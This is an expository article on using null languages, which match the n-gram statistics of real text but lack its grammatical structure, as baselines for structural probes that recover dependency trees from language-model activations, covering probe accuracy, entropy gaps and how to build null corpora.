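# Null languages with matched statistics as controls for structural probes

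## What structural probes measure and why their accuracy needs a baseline

In research on language models, a null language is a comparison language that shares chosen statistics with a real language, such as how often each word or short run of words occurs, but lacks the structure under test. It serves as a control for experiments in which researchers train a small map, called a probe, to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from a language model's internal activations. When the probe recovers most of the tree, researchers infer that the model learned grammar. This inference is weak because the probe might be almost as accurate on a model that had learned only word frequencies and common word pairs. Researchers can estimate that baseline accuracy by training a second model on a null language and probing it in the same way.

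### Tokens, activations and trees

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it can predict hidden tokens. Some models predict the next token, and others predict a token blanked out in the middle of a sentence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. These vectors are called activations, and no part of them carries a grammatical label. They include information from the surrounding text, so "bank" has a different activation next to "river" than next to "loan".

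Linguists often describe the grammar of a sentence with a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. The root is usually the main verb. In "The cat chased a mouse", the root is "chased", the two nouns attach to it, and each article attaches to its noun. Each attachment is an edge, so the five words have four edges. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, and a word's depth is its distance from the root. Words that are closer together in the sentence can be farther apart in the tree. In the example, "a" comes right after "chased" but is two edges away from it, while "mouse" comes one word later and is only one edge away. A sentence's gold tree is its correct tree, usually derived from human annotation.

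To train a probe, a researcher freezes the language model, runs annotated sentences through it, and fits the probe to predict the annotations from the model's activations. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. As Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, such a probe differs from an ordinary parser in little but the researcher's purpose, which is to use the probe's score to learn about the language model rather than to parse well.

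### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed a probe for the whole tree at once. Their hypothesis was geometric: some linear transformation of the activations arranges the words of a sentence so that the distances between them match the distances in the tree. Write h_i for the activation of word i, a vector of m numbers, and B for a matrix with k rows and m columns. The probe computes

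d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀ BᵀB (h_i − h_j)

which amounts to multiplying the difference between two activations by B and taking the squared length of the result. The entries of B are the only numbers that training changes. For a sentence of n words, with d_T for distance in the gold tree, the error is

(1/n²) Σ | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

summed over all pairs of words i and j, and gradient descent looks for the B that makes this as small as possible over the whole training corpus. A single matrix has to serve every sentence, and every pair of words counts, not only the pairs that share an edge. Hewitt and Manning fitted the squared distance because it worked better than the plain one, and they left open why. They also found that B can be small. Raising k beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, although the activations had 768 or 1,024 numbers each. A companion probe fits the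 squared length of Bh_i to the depth of word i, which tells the head of an edge from its dependent.

The distances between words determine the tree, since words at distance 1 are neighbours in it. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) describes a one-to-one correspondence between sets of distances and undirected trees, and notes that even the order of the distances is enough. Predicted distances never match the tree distances exactly, so Hewitt and Manning drew the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of gold edges that this spanning tree contains. It ignores each edge's direction and grammatical label and leaves out punctuation.

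Suppose a trained probe returns the following values for "The cat chased a mouse". The numbers are invented. They are in ascending order because Kruskal's algorithm, one standard method, goes down such a list and joins each pair of words unless a path already connects them.

| Pair | Distance in gold tree | Squared distance from probe | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The – cat | 1 | 0.9 | joined |
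| a – mouse | 1 | 1.1 | joined |
| cat – chased | 1 | 1.2 | joined |
| chased – a | 2 | 1.4 | joined, wrongly |
| chased – mouse | 1 | 1.6 | skipped, already connected |
| cat – mouse | 2 | 2.2 | skipped |
| The – chased | 2 | 2.3 | skipped |
| cat – a | 3 | 2.6 | skipped |
| The – mouse | 3 | 3.1 | skipped |
| The – a | 4 | 3.5 | skipped |

The result contains three of the four gold edges, so the UUAS is 75%. The fit is close overall (the error by the formula above is about 0.25), but one pair is in the wrong order, which caused the missing edge. The resulting tree simply joins each word to the next, so a procedure that always joined neighbours, without using any activations, would also have scored 75%.

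Hewitt and Manning used that same procedure as one of their baselines. They tested two models, ELMo and BERT, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with grammatical annotation. ELMo is a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and BERT is a transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words.

| What supplies the distances | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Word vectors alone, without context (ELMo0) | 26.8 |
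| Chain: each word joined to the next, no activations | 48.9 |
| Average of the sentence's word vectors, with weights that halve at each step away (Decay0) | 51.7 |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer (Proj0) | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The bare word vectors do worse than the chain because two occurrences of "the" in one sentence get the same vector, and no matrix B can put them in different places. The chain's 48.9 means that about half of all gold edges join neighbouring words. The untrained layer, which is the same size as ELMo but has none of its training, gets 59.8. ELMo gets 77.0, so training adds 17.2 points, much less than one might infer from the headline figure. The comparison has no untrained counterpart for BERT.

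These scores come from 2018 models, but researchers still use the method. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied it to Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, applied it to five models, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Probing as a whole has become less common, though. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models and found that BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results. The number of probing studies of BERT and similar models fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023, which they suggest may be because the method's limits had become better known.

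### A probe that learns the task itself

In his plain-language account, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt acknowledges that a probe can show only whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract, not whether the model learned it. This leaves three other possible explanations for a high score: the probe may have learned the task from its own training data, word identity and position may be enough to produce the score, or the model may have learned short-range statistics but no tree structure.

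The way a probe's own learning can raise its accuracy is easiest to see in part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the label "verb". The model's vector only has to identify the word for this to work.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. Grammar can't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still gives this as the standard definition.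 On ELMo's first layer, a linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

For dependency edges, the random rule linked each word type to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with one matrix, reached 89.0% accuracy on real edges and 82.4% on these random edges. The one-layer network did slightly better on the random edges (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

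The structural probe does rather well on this kind of test. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), Limisiewicz and Mareček trained structural probes on randomly generated trees and found that the probes' predictions correlated only very weakly with those trees, even on the training sentences. A linear map onto distances has little capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Manning's baselines support the same conclusion. A probe that could learn to parse from any informative vectors should have done so from the averaged word vectors, but with those it barely beat the chain baseline.

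Control tasks are themselves flawed because they assume that only the probe can supply the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. Selectivity would therefore rank it the worst of the probes compared, but the study's other tests ranked it best. This happens because the activations already contain word identity in a usable form, so a good control score partly reflects the model. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers is consistent with this. From ELMo's first layer to its second, their linear probe lost 0.6 points of accuracy but gained 5.4 points of selectivity, and they suggest that word identity is simply harder to access in the second layer.

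Recent papers still use variants of the random-label control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position instead of by word, because position was the shortcut available in that experiment. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) shuffles the labels of the training sentences and calls the result a null probe. In all these designs, researchers scramble the labels but leave the language model unchanged, so the results cannot show what the model learned from its training text.

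### Words and positions

A score may also come from information that any reasonable encoding of a sentence preserves, such as which words it contains and in what order. Hewitt and Manning chose baselines to account for this: the chain for position, ELMo0 for word identity, and the decaying average for a crude mixture of both. The untrained network controls for more, because its random weights still blend each word's vector with those of its neighbours, using the same architecture and dimensions as the trained model. The comparison therefore accounts for what the architecture contributes without training, which can be large. In Hewitt and Liang's edge-prediction task, a bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. A significance test over many untrained copies can show whether such a lead is larger than chance would produce.

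Word position affects what structural probes recover. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe is more likely to link words that are closer together. In simple sentences with adverbs inserted between subject and verb, a separation of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". For words ten levels deep in the tree, the trained probe did about as well as the raw activations without any matrix B. Position accounts for many of these errors, but it can't explain the whole score, because the probes still scored far above a baseline built on linear distance alone.

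### Short-range statistics without a tree

A model trained on English text might learn only which words tend to follow which, over stretches of two or three words. It would learn that "the" comes before nouns and adjectives, that "has" often comes before a participle, and that certain words often occur together. Its activations would sort words into rough grammatical classes and mark which neighbours belong together. A linear map could turn much of that into correct short edges. Yet the model would not represent hierarchical structure, in which phrases nest inside clauses and clauses inside other clauses, and words are related by their place in the tree, whatever their distance in the string.

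A model that does not represent trees could still score well, because half of the gold edges join neighbouring words. Vigneaux and colleagues scored each grammatical relation separately, and their results fit what one would expect from such a model. Recovery was best for relations with set phrasing, such as multi-word expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst for relations that link two clauses. Frequency in the corpus does not explain this ranking. The distance between the related words and the variety of the heads explain most of the variation. I would not take this as proof that the model lacks trees, since a model that did represent them could also represent long and varied relations less sharply.

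Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how predictable each word was to the model and found that predictability had little or no effect on whether the probe recovered the word's edges. This is evidence against the probe relying on familiar word sequences, because it should then have recovered fewer edges for surprising words. The test is indirect, however, because a word can be surprising even when its class is predictable. For example, a noun is likely after "the", even if the particular noun is unexpected.

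*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probe scores with behaviour across 32 models. The behavioural test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The properties that make a model's trees easier to recover may therefore not be the ones that make it good at grammar.

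None of the familiar controls isolates short-range statistics. Random labels test the probe, and word vectors and the chain contain no learned knowledge of word sequences. The untrained network has learned nothing, so when a trained model beats it by 17.2 points, the gain combines the effects of everything the model learned in training, from common word pairs to, perhaps, syntax trees.

### A language with nothing to find

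The baseline requires a model that learned the surface statistics of a language but had no tree structure to learn, and a null language provides the training text for it. The target language is the one whose structure is in question, here English. A program can generate a simple null language for English by drawing each word at random according to how often it follows the previous two words in English. The output has English words in roughly English proportions and familiar three-word sequences, but the program never keeps track of an open clause that it must later complete. A researcher trains a model on this text with the same architecture and training budget as the original model. In the simplest arrangement, the researcher then runs the same annotated English sentences through both models and trains a new probe on each. The excess accuracy is the original model's probe score minus the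 null-language model's.

The comparison would show how much of ELMo's 17.2-point gain short-range statistics can account for. In a hypothetical case where the null-trained model scored 70, they would account for 10.2 points, and the remaining 7 points of ELMo's 77.0 would need another explanation. If the null-trained model instead scored 61, they would account for only 1.2 points, leaving 16 unexplained.

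Several groups have built controls similar to a null language with matched statistics. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order, and recovered none of their results. Scrambling preserves word frequencies but destroys word sequences, so this control cannot show whether two- and three-word statistics alone would produce the results. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical transformers on two artificial sources with the same surface statistics. In the hierarchical source, one hidden variable influences every segment of a sequence. In the flat source, that variable is averaged away. They compared the models' internal mechanisms but did not fit tree probes. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell instead used nonce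 sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones.

The practice has no settled name. "Null language" is a descriptive label that borrows "null" from the null hypothesis of statistics. The work appears under the terms shuffled pre-training, flat data-generating processes, n-gram baselines and nonsense-word probing. These terms come from separate literatures on probing, training with artificial grammars and the internal mechanisms of transformers, and they do not always mean the same thing. The null probe of the grammaticality study, for instance, uses ordinary text and shuffles only the labels, so it involves no null language.

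## What it means for two languages to share statistics

A null language can match the statistics of English for single words only, for three-word sequences, or for much longer sequences. This choice affects what a comparison with English can show, which is easiest to see in a language small enough to calculate by hand.

The target language in this example has two equally likely sentences, "a x a" and "b x b". Its one rule is that the last letter repeats the first. The x is the same in both sentences, so it gives no clue to the other letters. The rule stands in for a grammatical dependency between non-adjacent words, such as subject-verb agreement. Two sentences are too few for real hierarchical structure, but the same arithmetic applies to larger languages. Every sentence ends with a boundary mark, which counts as a token, and a corpus is a long series of sentences drawn independently.

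### Equal frequencies

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, called a unigram, bigram or trigram when n is 1, 2 or 3. The frequency of an n-gram is its count divided by the number of n-grams of that length in the corpus. Two languages match at order n if every n-gram has the same frequency in both. They then match at every lower order too, because the frequencies of longer sequences add up to those of shorter ones. In the toy target, the four tokens (a, b, x and the boundary) each make up a quarter of the corpus. Eight bigrams occur, each with a frequency of 1/8.

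A table of n-gram frequencies can belong to a language only if each sequence of n−1 tokens appears as often at the start of an n-gram as at the end of one, since both totals count the same sequence. *Lossy compression of discrete sources via Viterbi algorithm* (2010) proves that this condition is also sufficient, by constructing a Markov chain of order n−1 with the required frequencies. Such a chain picks each token with probabilities that depend only on the previous n−1 tokens. Frequencies counted in a real corpus meet the condition, except for a possible mismatch caused by the tokens at its two ends.

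Many different languages can match the target at order 2. A language with the sentences "a x b" and "b x a" has the same eight bigrams as the target, at the same frequencies, yet its last letter depends on its first just as strictly. It would be useless as a null language because a model trained on it would also learn to relate the two letters. A language in which "a x a", "a x b", "b x a" and "b x b" are equally likely also has the same bigrams at the same frequencies, but its first and last letters are independent.

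### Expected frequencies and exact counts

Suppose the target corpus contains 500 copies of each toy sentence, so that "a x" occurs 500 times. A null language matches this corpus in expectation if it gives "a x" the same probability as in the target corpus. A null corpus sampled from it will contain roughly 500 occurrences. Matching in counts is stricter and requires exactly 500 occurrences of "a x", and the exact count of every other bigram.

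Statisticians draw the same distinction for other kinds of artificial data. Theiler and Prichard's *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing* contrasts "typical realizations", which come from a model fitted to the data, with "constrained" ones, which match the data exactly on chosen statistics. In the simplest case, given in *Surrogate time series*, shuffling a sequence preserves every value in it, while drawing from the same values with replacement preserves their frequencies only on average.

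The difference hardly matters for common n-grams. A fresh sample of 1,000 sentences from the toy target would contain 500 copies of "a x a" on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The difference matters more for rare n-grams, because a word that occurs once in the target corpus will be missing from a sampled null corpus of the same size about 37% of the time. Since a large share of the distinct words in natural text occur only once, a sampled null language loses part of the vocabulary.

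Exact counts also have a statistical advantage. Theiler and Prichard found that typical realizations give a reliable test only if the test statistic has the same distribution under every process that fits the null hypothesis. Constrained realizations do not require this. Probe accuracy probably lacks this property, since accuracy is likely to vary with vocabulary and word frequency. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) uses constrained artificial sequences to test whether a sequence has Markov order n or n+1, and the test is valid at any sample size.

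### The most random language that matches

Many languages match the target at order n. The standard choice among them is the one with the highest entropy, because it has no regularities beyond those that follow from the shared frequencies.

Entropy measures unpredictability. A choice among outcomes with probabilities p has an entropy of −Σ p log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and an outcome that is certain has 0. We write h_n for the entropy of a token given the n−1 tokens before it. As Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) show in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, h_n never rises as n grows, and it approaches a limit h, the entropy rate. The entropy rate is the uncertainty that remains about the next token given all the tokens before it.

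The highest-entropy language that matches the target at order n is the Markov chain of order n−1, and the proof is short:

1. Extra information about the past cannot increase uncertainty on average, so no language has an entropy rate above its own h_n.
2. The value of h_n depends only on n-gram frequencies, so all languages that match at order n have the same h_n, and none can exceed it.
3. In the Markov chain, tokens further back than n−1 add nothing to the prediction, so its entropy rate equals h_n.
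4. In any other matching language, some earlier token does help, which puts its entropy rate below h_n.

Kiriukhin (2026), in *Entropy-Rate Selection for Partially Observed Processes*, proves a version of this in which dependence may reach one token further back than the matched n-grams allow. The entropy then falls short of the maximum by a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the extra token reveals about the next one when the tokens in between are already known. If only unigram frequencies are fixed, each token in the most random language is drawn independently. *A derivation of the master equation from path entropy maximization* (2012) gives a counterpart in physics, where maximising entropy with the joint probabilities of successive states fixed also leads to a Markov process.

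In the toy case, the target and its reversed version ("a x b", "b x a") each have an entropy of 1 bit per sentence, and the language with all four sentences has 2 bits. The Markov chain with the same bigrams has 4 bits per sentence.

### The entropy gap

The distance between a target and its null language is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode target text with a code designed for the null language. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate. Write p for the target's probabilities and q for the null's. The extra cost is the average, over target text, of

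log₂ p(token | whole past) − log₂ q(token | last n−1 tokens)

The average of the p term is −h by definition. The null language copies the target's own probabilities for a token after each run of n−1 tokens, so the average of the q term is −h_n. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap per token = h_n − h

The null language's entropy rate is h_n, so the gap is also how much more random it is than the target. Crutchfield and Feldman analyse the same quantity as a redundancy per symbol. They describe regularities that an observer misses as turning into apparent randomness, whereas in a null language that randomness is real.

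The toy target has 1 bit of entropy spread over four tokens (three letters and a boundary), so h is 0.25. The other values follow from the frequencies.

| Matching order n | h_n (bits per token) | Gap per token | Gap per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unigrams) | 2 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 2 (bigrams) | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 (trigrams) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

### Three bits, of which one is agreement

In the target, "a" is followed by "x" when it comes first and by a boundary when it comes last, each half the time. The bigram null does not encode position, so after every "a" or "b" it produces "x" or a boundary with equal probability. Half of its sentences therefore have one letter, a quarter have three and an eighth have five. The mean length is still three, because the boundary mark is as frequent as in the target, but the lengths are distributed very differently.

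The table compares the probabilities that the two languages give to each step of "a x a". The last column is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio.

| Step | Target | Bigram null | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence starts with "a" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "x" follows, not a boundary | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The next letter is "a", not "b" | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The sentence ends | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

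Only one of the three bits concerns the agreement between first and last letter. The other two concern when a sentence continues and when it ends. The comparison therefore mixes two kinds of regularity, and if a model trained on the target did better than one trained on this null language, the advantage could come from sentence length alone. The split in bits can't be used to divide up the difference in probe accuracy, because no fixed rate converts bits to UUAS points.

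A bigram null indexed by position removes the confusion by keeping a separate bigram table for each position in the sentence, so that "a" in first place is always followed by "x" and "a" in third place always ends the sentence. The result is the language with four equally likely sentences, which is exactly 1 bit from the target because it lacks the agreement.

A trigram null has the opposite defect. The trigrams "a x a" and "b x b" contain the whole rule, so a chain that matches them generates only the target's own sentences. In the terms of *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011), the target has Markov order 2, and h_n equals h once the matched n-grams are longer than the Markov order. A null-trained model would then learn the same rule as the model under test, so the excess accuracy would be zero apart from noise, however well both models had learned it.

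Matching can thus be too weak or too strong. If k tokens stand between two dependent words, n-grams of k+2 tokens contain both words, so the matching order should be at most k+1. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", a null language matched at order 5 would keep "keys to the cabinet are" at its original frequency. No order above 1 can remove the direct association between neighbouring words, and about half of all gold edges join neighbours. (Short n-grams may also reveal longer edges indirectly.)

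Finite corpora make the problem worse. As n grows, more runs of n−1 tokens occur only once and so have only one recorded continuation. A chain fitted to raw counts then copies long stretches of its source, even if the underlying language has much higher entropy. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* describes the same effect in hypothesis testing, where over-constrained artificial data match the real data too closely and weaken the test.

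### A grammar with a measurable gap

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, calculated a similar gap exactly for a small artificial grammar. A hidden root symbol expands into two hidden symbols, and each of these produces two tokens. The task is to predict the fourth token. The third token helps because it has the same parent, while the first two help only through the latent variables higher up. The relevant quantity is

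H(X₄ | X₃) − H(X₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃)

where H is the entropy of the fourth token given the tokens after the bar. All sentences have four tokens, so this corresponds to the gap left by a position-indexed bigram null, with no contribution from sentence length.

They then trained transformers on such grammars. In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely expansions, the models learned to predict from the third token, then made almost no progress until training time had increased roughly a thousandfold, when they began to use the first two tokens. The training time needed for the first stage grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, and the time for the second grew in proportion to V³. In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a few likely expansions, the models learned everything in one step, in a time proportional to √V.

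This complicates a comparison with equal training budgets. On a dense grammar, a model whose training stops on the plateau predicts no better than a table of neighbouring pairs. If it showed no excess accuracy over a null-trained model despite the large gap between the languages, the reason could be too little training.

### The gap in real text

For natural language, h_n approaches its limit slowly. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated next-token entropy at different context lengths on TinyStories (machine-written children's stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). Direct counting is infeasible because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they used the prediction loss of trained transformers, which is an upper bound on the entropy. They modelled the remaining gap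 to the limit as a power of the context length and fitted exponents of −0.325 for TinyStories and −0.265 for WikiText.

At those rates, doubling the context closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. A trigram null uses two tokens of context. If the power law held up to 32 tokens, a null with that much context would still have about 40% of the trigram null's gap on TinyStories and nearly half on WikiText. Raising the matching order therefore still leaves a substantial difference between null and target, at least in principle.

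The size of the gap in bits is uncertain because nobody knows h for English. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed trends may reflect limited data as much as the language itself. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how many bits language models need per character of real text. On web text this number was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters, but on poetry it seemed to level off. The number is an upper limit on h, so subtracting it from h_n, in the same units, gives a lower limit on the gap, which may be the best figure available for English.

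Tables of counts are also inadequate for long contexts. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built "tree-grams", text generators with separate settings for context length and model capacity. The tree-grams' predictions stayed close to the estimated n-gram entropy up to about eight tokens, far beyond the range of the counting methods they tested. The generated text was coherent at the level of words with n = 3 and sentences with n = 32. However, tree-grams combine tokens through a tree-shaped network. A short context limits how far dependence can reach in their output, but the output may still have hierarchical structure within that range.

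### How dependence decays with distance

The entropy gap is a single number and does not show how far apart the dependent tokens are. Researchers measure this with the mutual information between two tokens at distance d, the average number of bits that one token reveals about the other. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that mutual information behaves very differently in Markov chains than in some grammars.

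Take a chain of order 1 and let M be its matrix of transition probabilities. The probabilities d steps ahead are the entries of M multiplied by itself d times. For large d they have the form

(M^d)_ba ≈ μ_b + λ^d A_ba

where μ_b is the overall frequency of token b, A is a fixed matrix and λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of M, which is smaller than 1 in absolute value. As d grows, the starting token a matters less and less. The mutual information shrinks in proportion to λ^(2d), which is exponential decay. In a two-symbol chain that repeats the previous symbol 90% of the time, λ is 0.8. Neighbouring symbols there share 0.53 bits, symbols ten steps apart share about 0.008, and symbols twenty steps apart about 0.0001.

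The same holds for higher orders, because a chain that uses the last n−1 tokens becomes an ordinary chain if each run of n−1 tokens counts as one state. Lin and Tegmark extended the result to hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved chain produces the visible tokens. Their result requires that every state can eventually lead to every other and that the chain has no fixed cycle. The toy bigram null violates the second condition because it always alternates between a letter from {a, b} and either "x" or a boundary. A token therefore determines which of these two groups a later token belongs to, at any distance, which provides 1 bit of information. However, whether the letter was "a" or "b" does not affect any later token.

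In a hierarchical grammar, dependence can take a shortcut through the tree. Suppose every symbol expands into q symbols, again and again. Two tokens at distance d then have their nearest common ancestor about log_q d levels up, so the path between them has about 2 log_q d edges. If mutual information decays exponentially along that path, as q^(−γ × path length) for some constant γ, the result is

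q^(−2γ log_q d) = d^(−2γ)

which is a power law in d. With q = 2, tokens 1,024 places apart are only about 20 edges apart. If each edge preserved 80% of a correlation, about 1% would survive the trip through the tree. A chain that lost the same share at each of 1,024 steps would retain about 10⁻⁹⁹.

Lin and Tegmark proved only that some context-free grammars have power-law decay. Context-free grammars rewrite one symbol at a time without regard to its surroundings. They include the simpler regular grammars, which generate the same languages as hidden Markov models and so cannot produce a power law. Slow decay is therefore common in hierarchical languages but is not part of the definition of hierarchy.

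They also measured the effect on what amounts to a null language, text generated from a Markov model of character pairs estimated from Wikipedia. At separations of about five characters and more, this text had less than a fifth of the mutual information of text from a recurrent network trained on the same source. In real English, mutual information roughly followed a power law, although markup seemed to account for much of the long-range information in the Wikipedia sample.

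A power law in real text need not come from grammar. Scheibner and colleagues found that strong correlations between characters fade within 5 to 10 characters, while weak ones persist for thousands. In web text, the weak ones fell with distance d as d^(−0.12), so a tenfold increase in d reduced them by only about a quarter. As they point out, correlations can extend further than direct dependence, and a shared hidden variable, much like a topic, could also link distant parts of a text. A Markov null language removes topical coherence along with grammar. Since a structural probe processes one sentence at a time, correlations across thousands of characters provide little information about the trees it recovers.

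### Length, position and distance between linked words

The toy example shows that equal n-gram frequencies do not guarantee equal sentence lengths. Length affects the UUAS when the test sentences come from different languages. A tree chosen without regard to the words recovers, on average, 2/k of the gold edges in a sentence of k words, which is 67% for three words and 10% for twenty. Testing both models on the same English sentences removes this problem from the test, but sentence lengths can still differ in training. A null-trained model trained mostly on short sentences has had little training on later positions.

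Position within the sentence needs matching for a similar reason. Certain words tend to open or close a sentence, and a model can learn this without learning anything about trees. A position-indexed null language preserves these tendencies, but it requires dividing the same data among many more tables.

The distance between linked words matters because structural probes more readily link words that are close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues separated this effect from that of tree depth with centre-embedded sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are neighbours, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine words apart. Greater depth lowers accuracy when distance stays constant, but the probes recovered the deeper pairs in these sentences better, so distance outweighed depth. Distance and depth were also the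 best predictors in a statistical model that the researchers trained to predict the probe's successes on ordinary text.

They suggest several causes for the preference for neighbours. Most links in the probe's training sentences join neighbours, which may teach the probe itself to prefer short links. The language model may also encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or represent some of the structure imperfectly. For adjacent subjects and verbs in centre-embedded sentences, the model's raw activations did as well as the trained probes, so at least some of the preference existed before any probe was trained.

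This bias can distort a comparison between languages with their own gold trees. If linked words are one token apart in one language and three in the other, the probe will probably score higher on the language with the shorter links, even if both models learned their grammars equally well. The languages should therefore have the same distribution of link distances, or researchers should compare accuracy separately at each distance. When both models read the same English sentences, the gold distances are identical, but an overall score can still hide a difference confined to the longer links.

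## How to build a null language

After choosing which statistics to match, the researcher needs to produce a corpus that has those statistics and as little other structure as possible. Some methods rearrange the target corpus, and others sample new text from a model of it. In practice, each method either leaves in some structure the researcher meant to remove or removes some they meant to keep.

### Drawing words by frequency

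A null language with matching order 1 needs only a table of word frequencies. The researcher counts how often each word occurs in the target corpus, then draws each word of the null corpus independently in those proportions. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion tokens of such a language, which they call RAND, as a baseline for artificial languages with more structure.

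Drawing words at random from the table removes word order and the tendency of neighbouring sentences to share a subject. If the sentence boundary is treated as another token in the table and sentences average 20 words, about 5% of the null sentences will be empty and another 5% will have more than 60 words. Taking the sentence lengths from the target corpus and drawing only the words at random avoids this.

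Resampling whole words preserves the structure inside them, which is easy to overlook. If a model reads "walking" as two tokens, "walk" and "ing", those tokens stay in order when whole words are resampled. *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) reports an experiment with text made by drawing at random from 30,000 words in Amazon reviews, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the r-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/(r + 2.7)). Models pre-trained on this text still outperformed models without pre-training. The advantage disappeared only when the words were synthetic, which the paper attributes to the loss of morphology. Matching only the frequencies of the model's tokens therefore requires resampling tokens rather than words.

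A null language for English needs the counts of actual English words, because Zipf's law reproduces the shape of the frequency curve but doesn't by itself give each word its own frequency. Rohweder and colleagues used a Zipf distribution for their n-gram baseline, which suits a comparison between artificial languages.

### Sampling from an n-gram model

For a higher matching order, the researcher estimates the Markov chain described earlier and samples from it:

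1. Put n−1 boundary marks before each sentence of the target corpus and one after it, and count all n-grams.
2. For each history (a run of n−1 tokens), divide the count of each token that follows it by the total for that history.
3. Start from n−1 boundary marks, draw a token with these probabilities, and append it.
4. Repeat with the latest n−1 tokens as the history, until the draw produces a boundary mark.

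In expectation, the output matches the n-gram frequencies within sentences. Tokens too far apart to share an n-gram can depend on each other only through the tokens between them. Each sentence is independent of the one before.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with n = 3 gives 2.5 billion possible histories, and most never occur in any corpus. The standard response is smoothing, which moves some probability from n-grams in the corpus to n-grams absent from it. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested three versions. The simplest adds a constant λ to every count.

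Smoothing is essential for scoring new text, where a single unseen n-gram would otherwise make the probability of the whole text zero. A generator doesn't need it, because every history it reaches came from the corpus and has at least one recorded continuation. Smoothing can also ruin the match between the generated text and the corpus. If a history occurs 10 times in a corpus with a vocabulary of 50,000, setting λ = 1 adds 50,000 counts to those 10, so nearly every draw after that history would be a word picked at random from the vocabulary.

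Raw counts have the opposite fault, because at high n the generator copies its source. Das and colleagues found that 60% of the 8-grams in their 529-million-token sample of TinyStories occurred only once. If nine steps in ten have only one recorded continuation, the generator chooses between continuations only once every ten tokens on average and copies the corpus in between. The copied runs contain whole grammatical phrases, including grammatical links that span more than n tokens. A model trained on such text would learn partly from real English, which would raise the baseline and make the excess accuracy too small.

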